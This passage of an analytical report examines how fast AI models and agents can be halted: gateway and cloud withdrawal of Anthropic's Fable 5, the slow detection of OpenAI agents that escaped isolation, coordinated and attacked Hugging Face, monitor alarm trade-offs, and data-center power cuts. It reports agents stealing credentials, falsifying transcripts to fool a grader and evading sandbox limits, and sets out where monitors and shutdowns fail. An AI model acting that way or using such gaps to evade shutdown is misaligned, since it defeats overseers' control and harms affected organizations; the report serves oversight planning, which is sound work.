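A customer's request first reaches a gateway, software that checks the customer's account and the requested model's name before passing the request to a running copy of the model. The quickest way to withdraw a model is to make the gateway reject requests for it. The copies stay loaded in the chips' memory, but customers can no longer reach them.

A developer can block requests only at its own gateway. Customers who buy access through Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry send their requests to that cloud company, which has to block the model. The cloud company may also hold the copies of the model. Microsoft (2026), for example, describes the Claude models in Foundry as hosted on Azure, its cloud.

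Rejecting new requests may not end the work already under way. If the gateway checks requests only on arrival, the model can finish any answer it has started, usually within minutes. Batch jobs can last longer. A customer submits thousands of requests at once and collects the answers up to a day later, so the operator may have to cancel the queue separately. An agent sends a new request for every step, so it stops at its next step unless its software switches to another model.

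The last step is to shut down the copies in memory, which the machines' operator can do through the scheduler. This is usually less urgent, because a copy that receives no requests does nothing. It becomes urgent if responders no longer trust the gateway. An agent with stolen administrator credentials, like those OpenAI's agents obtained in July, might be able to reach the copies without going through it.

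| Step | Who controls it | What continues if nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the model at the developer's gateway | Developer | Use through the developer's own apps and programming interface |
| Block the model on each cloud | Each cloud company | Use by that cloud's customers |
| End answers and batch jobs in progress | Whoever runs the gateway | Work that the gateway accepted before the block |
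| Shut down the copies in memory | Whoever runs the machines | Use by anyone with internal access |
| Remove the model from other firms' products | Each of those firms | Failed requests and error messages |

The first two steps end public access. Failing to take the last one is a nuisance for customers but doesn't keep the model running.

### The night of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on June 9, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners with fewer safeguards. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

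Reports of what happened the next day seem to conflict, partly because they treat two demands as one. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government made the first demand by phone at 1 p.m. Eastern time, giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline would have passed at about 2:30 p.m. with both models still running.

The second demand was a written directive from the Commerce Department, which used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as taking effect immediately. The 90 minutes applied to the phone call, although Thubron, in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, applies them to the directive.

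The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had been "begging them for hours" to cooperate, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* (2026). A person close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials had not begged or asked but had only set a deadline. The same report says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with senior officials. Both sides could be describing the same afternoon, in which the deadline passed, the calls continued, and the order followed when the calls failed.

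It is less clear when the talks began. An official told Axios that they had started early on Friday, but the person close to Anthropic said that officials first contacted Amodei around noon. Both accounts can be true only if the earlier talks involved other people at the company.

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9:01. He wrote a script that greeted the model about once a minute, and the last reply came at 9:58. A minute later, Anthropic's interface returned an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, an older model.

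Public access therefore ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and nine hours after the phone call. Willison tested only one account, so other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later, but Axios also reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m.

At 9:26 p.m., Amazon posted its own notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), telling customers that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". The request had been made by then, but the notice doesn't show when Amazon completed it. Anthropic had evidently contacted Amazon before Anthropic's own interface stopped responding.

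Google Cloud began selling Fable 5 on June 9 (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*), as did Microsoft. Both must have withdrawn it as well, because Anthropic promised on June 30 to re-enable it on all three clouds. Anthropic did not say in its post when any of them had withdrawn it. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant on June 12 (GitHub, 2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

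The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking users by location is much easier than blocking them by nationality. A gateway can estimate where a request comes from using its network address, and Anthropic already barred use from China. But a network address in Ohio doesn't reveal the user's citizenship. A business account may cover hundreds of employees, and a product such as Copilot sends requests on behalf of people who have no account with Anthropic. To keep its American users, Anthropic would have had to check their identities and persuade its cloud providers and business customers to do the same.

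A partial halt can take longer than a complete one, unless the developer has collected the necessary records beforehand. The easiest distinctions to make in an emergency are those the gateway already uses, such as account, model and approximate location. An order that depends on any other distinction is likely to cut off more people than its drafters intended.

The staged return fits this explanation. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, a group small enough to vet one by one. Anthropic probably did not restore limited access with nationality checks earlier in the month, although Thubron also reports a claim that it did. The claim comes from Legion LegalTech, a California company suing the government, which says some of its Canadian developers remained cut off afterward. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew its own report of a partial return on June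 18 and found both models still offline on June 22, and Anthropic's account of the period does not mention one.

The government lifted the controls on the evening of June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in less than a day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the restoration at 12:20 p.m. on July 1, and GitHub re-enabled the model in Copilot the same day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for about eighteen and a half days. Negotiation and building a new safeguard took up nearly all of that time.

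### How much of the delay was technical?

Anthropic did not explain in either of its posts what happened between 5:21 and 9:59 p.m. The company had to read the order, conclude that it could not comply by cutting off foreign users alone, and warn its clouds and customers. It had presumably decided by 8:50, when it announced the suspension. The 69 minutes after that are the part of the evening most likely to have been spent on technical work, but Anthropic may also have been waiting for its partners or giving customers time to finish.

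Accidents give a better idea of how quickly a change can spread. On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud failed around the world. According to Google's incident report, engineers had entered a policy change with blank fields into a database used by Service Control, the software that authorizes requests to Google's cloud services. The database copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and customers' requests failed because it could not authorize them.

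Fixing the failure took much longer. Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They used a "red button", Google's term for a switch that turns off a faulty part of the software, and finished rolling that out about 40 minutes after the failure began. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because many programs restarting at once overloaded the database.

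Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. An oversized configuration file spread across its network and crashed the software that read it. Starting at 11:20 UTC, many sites, including ChatGPT, became hard to reach. Cloudflare had most traffic flowing again by 14:30 and everything working by 17:06, nearly six hours after the failures began.

These outages show that the software between customers and a cloud service can cut off users in every region almost at once. A deliberate withdrawal also works through that software. The outages are still only indirect evidence about withdrawing a model, because nobody had to decide anything or check that the right customers had lost access, and the failures blocked far more than one model.

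Cloud companies normally release a change one region at a time, so that a mistake affects few customers. After the 2025 failure, Google said it would roll out globally replicated data more gradually. An emergency withdrawal would have to bypass such precautions, at the risk of blocking the wrong thing everywhere. The safest arrangement would be a switch for each model that engineers test in advance and that can only block that model.

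A later fault with Fable 5 suggests that such a switch is feasible, because one wrong access rule made the model unavailable in several products. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) records that on July 17 an erroneous requirement for usage credits prevented people from selecting the model in Claude.ai, Claude Code and other products. Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after its first notice, but the notices don't show how quickly the fault spread.

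A developer that had agreed on a procedure with its cloud providers could probably end public access within an hour of deciding to. Anthropic's 4 hours and 38 minutes is a realistic figure for a company acting on an unexpected order. There is no sign that Anthropic had rehearsed for one.

### What customers lost

The withdrawal broke software that requested Fable 5 by name. At GitLab, a platform for software developers, anyone who chose the model in the AI chat received an error, which raised error rates across the services behind the chat. Users had to choose another model by hand. GitLab fixed the problem by removing Fable 5 from its own gateway (*Duo*, 2026).

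Not every firm noticed quickly. The web host Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 a.m. Eastern time that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). This was more than six hours after Willison's script had stopped working. Netlify closed the incident two days later, with the model still unavailable.

Security teams had more at stake than most customers. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations, many of which were using it to find software flaws before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration on June 14 to lift its ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

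Users abroad lost access through a decision their own governments had no part in. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

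Still, Fable 5 was an easy model to lose, because it had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. GitHub's notice listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as unaffected, so Copilot users could switch to those. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or software companies had built on for a year would do more damage. An order covering all of a developer's models would do even more, since customers would then need a contract with a rival to carry on.

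The disruption could have been smaller if customers' software had switched to another model automatically. But automatic switching can undermine a halt meant to stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent's software may hand the task and the record of what it has done so far to the next model. Such a halt therefore has to disable the agent's account as well as the model.

### What kept running

The events of June 12 show that a developer can end public access to a closed-weight model within hours if it complies, but they provide little evidence of what happened to the model itself. Anthropic kept the weights, since it put the model back on sale on July 1. Willison's error message shows that the gateway was refusing requests, but customers could not have told whether copies of the model stayed in memory behind it for hours or days.

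The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Anthropic said it was removing access for "all users". In its statements, the company didn't specify whether American employees could still use the models internally for research.

Anthropic also complied while disagreeing. By the officials' account, it refused for hours to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then acted once it had a binding order. The June case did not test what would happen if a developer ignored such an order. The developer could keep its own gateway open, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each block the model for their own customers, and a cloud company could shut down any machines the developer rented from it. Only machines the developer owned would then keep running, and someone would have to cut them off by other means.

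It also did not test private deployments, in which a developer or cloud company installs a closed-weight model on a customer's own hardware. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models on servers that sit in customers' buildings, some of them with no connection to the internet. The customer can control every switch in the table above. If the installation has to renew a software license over the network, the developer can refuse the next renewal, and the copy stops when the current license expires, which could take up to a week if renewals are weekly. If the installation never connects to an outside network, the developer can only ask the customer to turn it off.

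Anthropic's post on the return of Fable 5 mentions only its own products and the three clouds, so the company probably had no copies elsewhere to recall. Its earlier models were available in more places. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that Claude had reached classified US government networks through Palantir, a defense software company. Such networks are cut off from the public internet, so blocking a model at Anthropic's public gateway would probably not stop a copy running inside one. Someone with access to the network would have to shut it down.

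## How long does it take to notice a dangerous system and decide to stop it?

Amazon raised the alarm about Fable 5 and the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it, so the company did not have to notice anything wrong itself. When a dangerous system is running inside a company, someone there has to see the danger and decide that it justifies a stop. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is the best record of how long this can take. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw signs that agents were using the internet without permission. The company began stopping its agents on July 19, about 54 days later.

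Nearly all the dates come from OpenAI. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judge in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in state laws, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. OpenAI disclosed several warnings it had missed, which makes its timeline easier to believe.

### Fifty-four days of warnings

The agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and they used it to post messages to each other and to get around their isolation. Many of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build working attacks on flawed software. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

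| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time an internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the agents and advise that stopping the run is not required | 32 days after the first internet access |
| July 5, 19:50 | After the package server fails, responders open a security incident and take the server offline | 8 days after the alert |
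| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | 2 days after the takedown |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | About a day or less after the restart |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents extract internal settings from Hugging Face. The intrusion lasts until July 13 | 3 days 5 hours after they regained access |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raises another alert | 8 days 7 hours after the first extraction |
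| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| July 20 | Responders remove the agents' accounts and finish blocking new test runs | Hours after the stop began |

Until July 5, the delay came mostly from people's judgment, because OpenAI already had the information. On June 27 the on-call staff worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but they saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that staff expected hacking in a hacking test, so a scan of the internal network may have looked like part of the test. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server on the evening of June 26, but responders found evidence of that only on July 5.

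The information also did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. They did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it and let the tests resume.

People at OpenAI stopped the server the same evening they agreed it had to stop. Responders opened the incident at 19:50, took the server offline that day and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later.

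After the restart, the delay was in detecting the problem. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work but not on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's systems failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

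OpenAI did not suspect its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Eight and a half days passed between the first extraction and the first attempt to stop the agents, and 97 percent of that time passed before any alert.

### Twelve hundred agents

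The attack had died down before OpenAI noticed it, so OpenAI's responders did not help stop it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that it faded after many agents' runs ended on July 12, but could not say why so many had ended at once. Covino and colleagues credit Hugging Face with stopping the attack. The ended runs and Hugging Face's actions may both have contributed.

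Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Over 50 agents were on the message board within a few hours of its first message. The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The number of attackers is therefore an estimate.

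A spot check would probably have found the problem. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 30,000, about 4 percent used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. Someone would still have had to read very long transcripts and recognize the problem.

### From the alert to the stop

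The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The agents kept working for the next five and a half hours. By 14:43 they were reading OpenAI's stored secrets, at 15:59 they took over a machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. One agent solved its test problem at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

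Responders spent part of that delay tracing the activity, because the alert pointed to accounts and they connected it with ExploitGym only later. OpenAI doesn't say how much time responders spent tracing and how much deciding.

OpenAI has since set time limits for raising an alert and responding to it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more computing power, which review the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the activity reaches this system. Paged staff then have 30 minutes to clear a severe alert or pause the activity, so the pause should come within about an hour.

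Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need evidence to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. On July 19, the rule would have called for a pause at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, assuming responders knew by then what to pause. A monitor attached to a particular job avoids uncertainty about what to pause, because its alert identifies the job.

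OpenAI's plan also sets severity levels, names the teams that must respond and specifies who may stop a run or approve a restart. This should help prevent a repeat of the early July failure, when the people who knew about the message board and the people handling the incident were on different teams. The company is building tools to end a test when paged staff don't answer, and its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

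The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, OpenAI requires it whenever they use tools.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

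OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the extraction at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10.

No outsider is known to have checked this. Wijk and colleagues say their assignment excluded OpenAI's response and its planned fixes, and they did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but doesn't say whether this was one of them.

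The claim is plausible, because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But OpenAI made the estimate after the fact, when it knew what to look for. It had tuned the monitors for its review of past runs to the behavior seen in the incident. Fortune adds that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI says it designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

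Some of the agents also tampered with the record. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different copy of the record. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and a model trying to fool the monitors might do better.

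The staff who received the June 27 alert understood much of what was happening but let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### The rule's first hard test

An OpenAI agent reached the internet through DNS on September 20. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

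Detection time had fallen from more than eight days in July to a quarter of an hour. The decision still took about five times the 30 minutes that the new rule allows for severe alerts. It is not clear that this alert counted as severe, but the agent had reached the internet from a run that OpenAI's safety case assumed could not connect to it.

The automatic shutdown may have slowed the decision. Staff who expect software to stop a dangerous run can assume that a run is safe because the software hasn't stopped it. A written rule could prevent this by requiring staff to stop the run themselves whenever an alert above a certain level doesn't trigger the automatic shutdown.

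Operators can stop a dangerous system within about an hour of noticing it. The UK's AI Security Institute began a round of cybersecurity tests on July 25 and noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. It stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those that had exceeded their limits. The institute had an easier job than OpenAI did in July, because the transfers came from a single round of tests that it was running itself. Even so, detection took up to three days, by far the longest delay.

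### False alarms and missed ones

Dangerous runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that Claude had broken into real organizations' systems in six of them, or about 4 in every 100,000 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent runs a day, and 4 of them are dangerous. It can set its monitor's alarm threshold high or low, and staff need half an hour to check each alert. The rate of dangerous runs is close to Anthropic's, but the other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

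| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs flagged (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous runs caught (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| False alarms per day | 10 | 100 |
| Dangerous runs missed per day | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 1 in 6 | 1 in 29 |
| Staff time per day | 6 hours | 52 hours |

Lowering the threshold catches 1.6 more dangerous runs a day and adds 90 false alarms, or about 56 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is more than about 56 times as bad as a false alarm. The table may overstate its benefit, because staff who find that 28 of every 29 alerts are false will tend to dismiss the real one too.

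The cost of a false alarm depends on how much the developer has to stop. Pausing one agent for half an hour costs almost nothing. Pausing a training run on 100,000 chips for an hour, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs $200,000. If every false alarm cost that much, the low threshold would be worth using only if a missed run caused more than about $11 million of damage. A developer that can pause a single agent can therefore afford a much more sensitive monitor than one that has to halt everything.

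Automatic shutdown saves staff time and removes the delay for deciding, but each of the 100 false alarms then stops someone's work. This is a good reason to reserve it for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI plans to, or for stops small enough to cause little disruption.

A weak monitor could quickly detect a group of misbehaving agents if its chances of flagging each one were independent. With a 5 percent chance per agent, it would have had a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one of the first 50 agents on the July message board, within hours of the first message.

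Detections of different agents are probably not independent. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring, tested on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20. The other 12 must have been caught in some trials and missed in others, so a single trial caught between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks on average. Repeating the test did not help with the 20 that were never caught. If a monitor fails to recognize a kind of behavior, it may miss all 1,200 agents engaged in it.

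### What the stop leaves behind

OpenAI's agents left programs and stolen credentials both inside and outside the company. On July 11, they put a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds and could have kept doing so after every agent had stopped. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them on its own.

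Neither side noticed Anthropic's incidents when they happened. Anthropic had told Claude that its test environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. By the time Anthropic stopped the tests, the harmful runs had finished and only the clean-up remained.

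In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The hidden code sent that company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

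The registry's security systems removed the package, but the credentials already copied still worked. Only their owner could cancel them, and the owner first had to learn of the theft.

In the remaining run, an internal research model decided that its target was real and ended the attack itself. This was the fastest decision to stop in any of these incidents because no human had to notice anything. The model had already broken into a company's application, though, so the owner still needed a warning. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

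In the AI Security Institute's tests, too, one agent used what another had left behind when an OpenAI model found and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The same model had opened a server in its test environment to the internet, but that server disappeared when the evaluation ended. Deleting a test environment can wipe whatever an agent keeps inside it, but accounts and tokens at outside companies remain until someone cancels them.

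Cleaning up takes at least as long as reaching the owner of every affected system. Anthropic began notifying the three organizations on July 27, four days after it stopped its tests. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and on July 30 it was still trying to contact the third.

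## Can a data center's power be cut within hours?

Staff inside a data center can switch off its computers within minutes. If a utility disconnects the site from the grid, that may only start the building's backup generators, which can run for hours and probably for days. The difference matters because a power cut is mostly a fallback for cases where an AI agent has taken over the management software or the developer refuses to act.

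### How electricity reaches the chips

Power arrives from the grid over a high-voltage line, and transformers at the site lower the voltage. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the transformers and the servers switches the servers to stored energy as soon as the grid falters. *Incident Review*, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published in January 2025, describes the main designs. A centralized UPS supplies 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) from a bank of batteries. Smaller units in the server racks supply 3 to 4 kilowatts each. Rotary units store energy in a spinning flywheel and use a clutch to start a diesel engine before the flywheel slows down.

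The batteries only have to last until the backup generators are running. The generators then power the servers and their cooling for as long as the fuel lasts. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer giving his own views in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, writes that "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

Some AI sites also generate their own electricity. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis uses gas turbines and that other data centers use small gas engines. Cutting grid power would not stop a site that can run entirely on its own turbines, so someone would have to shut off the gas or the turbines.

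Other sites have less backup power than an ordinary data center. Microsoft said in 2025 that reliable grid power let it leave out generators and UPS systems for the GPUs at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. This saves money, and a training run loses little work in an outage. GPUs without backup stop as soon as grid power is cut, so the largest training sites may be easier to cut off than an ordinary data center.

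### The operator's switch and the utility's switch

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button for fires and electrical accidents. It disconnects the equipment from the grid, the batteries and the generators at once, so the computers stop within seconds. Some operators don't install the button because one accidental press can shut down a whole room.

Without the button, staff can disconnect the building from the grid, but they have to disable the generators first because those start automatically when grid power is lost. The batteries then run down within minutes and the servers stop.

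A 100 MW site with centralized uninterruptible power supply (UPS) systems needs at least 20 to 50 of them, plus spares. If staff know where the dangerous system is running, they can therefore switch off that part of the building and leave the rest on. Otherwise, they have to either search for it or shut everything down.

A utility can open the breakers that connect the site to the grid, often remotely. The site's protective equipment then switches to batteries and starts the generators, as it would in a power outage caused by a storm.

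| Action | Who acts | What happens to the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-off | Site staff | Stops within seconds |
| Disable the generators, then disconnect from the grid | Site staff | Stops within minutes, when the batteries run down |
| Disconnect a site with no backup for its chips | Utility | Stops almost at once |
| Disconnect a site with diesel generators | Utility | Continues until the fuel runs out |
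| Disconnect a site with its own gas turbines | Utility | Continues while gas arrives, if the turbines can carry the load |

These times cover only the power cut itself. Someone must still reach the site, and if the operator won't cooperate, police or engineers have to get inside and find the right equipment in an unfamiliar high-voltage installation. An abrupt stop can also damage a site that runs on its own turbines, because the turbines lose their entire load at once. Malik's sources say that most equipment isn't designed for load swings as large as those AI computing already causes. This gives an operator a reason to hesitate, although a damaged turbine would be a minor loss in a real emergency.

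### How long a 100 MW site could run on diesel

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, or roughly 15 kilowatt-hours. The running time is therefore:

hours = gallons in the tanks × 15 ÷ load in kilowatts

A site drawing 100 MW, including cooling, burns about 6,700 gallons of fuel an hour. Fuel storage varies between data centers, so the table uses assumed tank sizes. The last column shows the case where the operator switches off everything except a 10 MW cluster of about 5,000 chips.

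| Fuel on site (assumed) | Whole site running | Only a 10 MW cluster running |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 gallons | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 160,000 gallons | 24 hours | 10 days |
| 320,000 gallons | 48 hours | 20 days |

Even the smallest tanks hold enough fuel to run the whole site for half a day. An operator who wanted to keep one system running could make the fuel last ten times as long by shutting down the other computers, though generators are less efficient at low load.

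Fuel deliveries could extend these times indefinitely. A road tanker carries about 9,000 gallons, so the whole site would need around 18 tankers a day, and police at the gate could easily stop them. The 10 MW cluster would need only one about every 13 hours. Air-quality permits often limit how long diesel generators may run, but an operator who ignores a shutdown order would probably ignore a permit too.

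Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle to a power cut as mainly legal, with technical problems that could also interfere. At a site with full backup power, the technical problem is just as serious, because the computers would keep running even if the law let officials order a utility to disconnect the building within five minutes. An order can work within hours only if it reaches someone who can disable the generators.

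### Data centers that kept running

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. At least three such events have occurred in Virginia since 2024, all after faults on power lines.

On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the voltage nearby for 42 to 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 MW of data-center load left the grid. The data centers' own controls had switched that load to backup power, and NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

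Most of that load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. NERC traced this to a control scheme that moves a building to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The event is evidence that many large sites can run for hours without the grid.

About 70 data centers took part, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger alchristie reproduces in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Roughly 40 did the same in February 2025, when another high-voltage line malfunctioned, again transferring about 1,500 MW.

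The largest transfer came on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup, and the loss of their demand raised the voltage, which drove another 1,099 MW off the grid. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures, perhaps because its findings are preliminary.

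These events show that losing grid power is routine for a data center, and that dozens of buildings can keep running through an outage at the same time. They don't show how long a site could last if the utility refused to reconnect it, because nobody was trying to shut these data centers down and their operators could reconnect when they liked.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

A power grid must continuously match generation to demand. When a large load disappears, the power plants briefly produce too much, their generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

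The July 2024 transfer did little harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, devices that support voltage when the lines are heavily loaded. In July 2026, PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30.

A deliberate cut to a single site should be easier for the grid to handle, because the utility can warn the grid operator beforehand. A 100 MW site is one-fifteenth of the demand that Virginia's grid lost in July 2024. Operators might take minutes to adjust power plants to the cut, and the grid could probably cope without any warning.

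Larger campuses are harder to disconnect. Malik reports that some planned AI campuses are more than five times the size of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center. Disconnecting one at full load would exceed the largest transfer PJM has ever handled. Cutting power to every AI data center in a region at once would strain the grid even more, particularly on a mild night, when demand is low and many power plants already run near their minimum. The grid operator would have to remove the load in stages.

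In July 2026, the second wave of data centers left the grid because the first wave's departure had raised the voltage. Cutting power to one campus could therefore push neighboring sites onto their generators. Those sites' customers would notice nothing, but the grid would lose more load than planned.

NERC warns that large loads could unbalance the grid again if they reconnect without a controlled ramp-up. If officials cut off the wrong site, they might therefore be unable to restore its full power immediately.

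Regulators have responded to the transfers by trying to keep data centers connected. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), the organization set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, and in 2025 it published its review of the Virginia event and a study of the risks. In May 2026 it issued an alert requiring responses by August 3. Texas's "ride-through" requirements, which took effect on August 1, require large loads to stay connected during brief disturbances.

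Data centers are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. On July 16, six days before the record transfer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first standards for them by December 31, 2026. PJM does not expect national ride-through requirements until 2027.

Ride-through rules would help the grid survive brief faults, but they wouldn't stop a data center from starting its generators after a long disconnection. The proposed registration of large sites could be more useful in an AI emergency. NERC's draft would cover sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW and at least 1 MW of computing. Power Magazine reports that the May alert calls for grid planners to collect sites' UPS settings and reconnection timing. A responder with those records would at least know which large sites are likely to keep running after a power cut.

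### What Texas can already order

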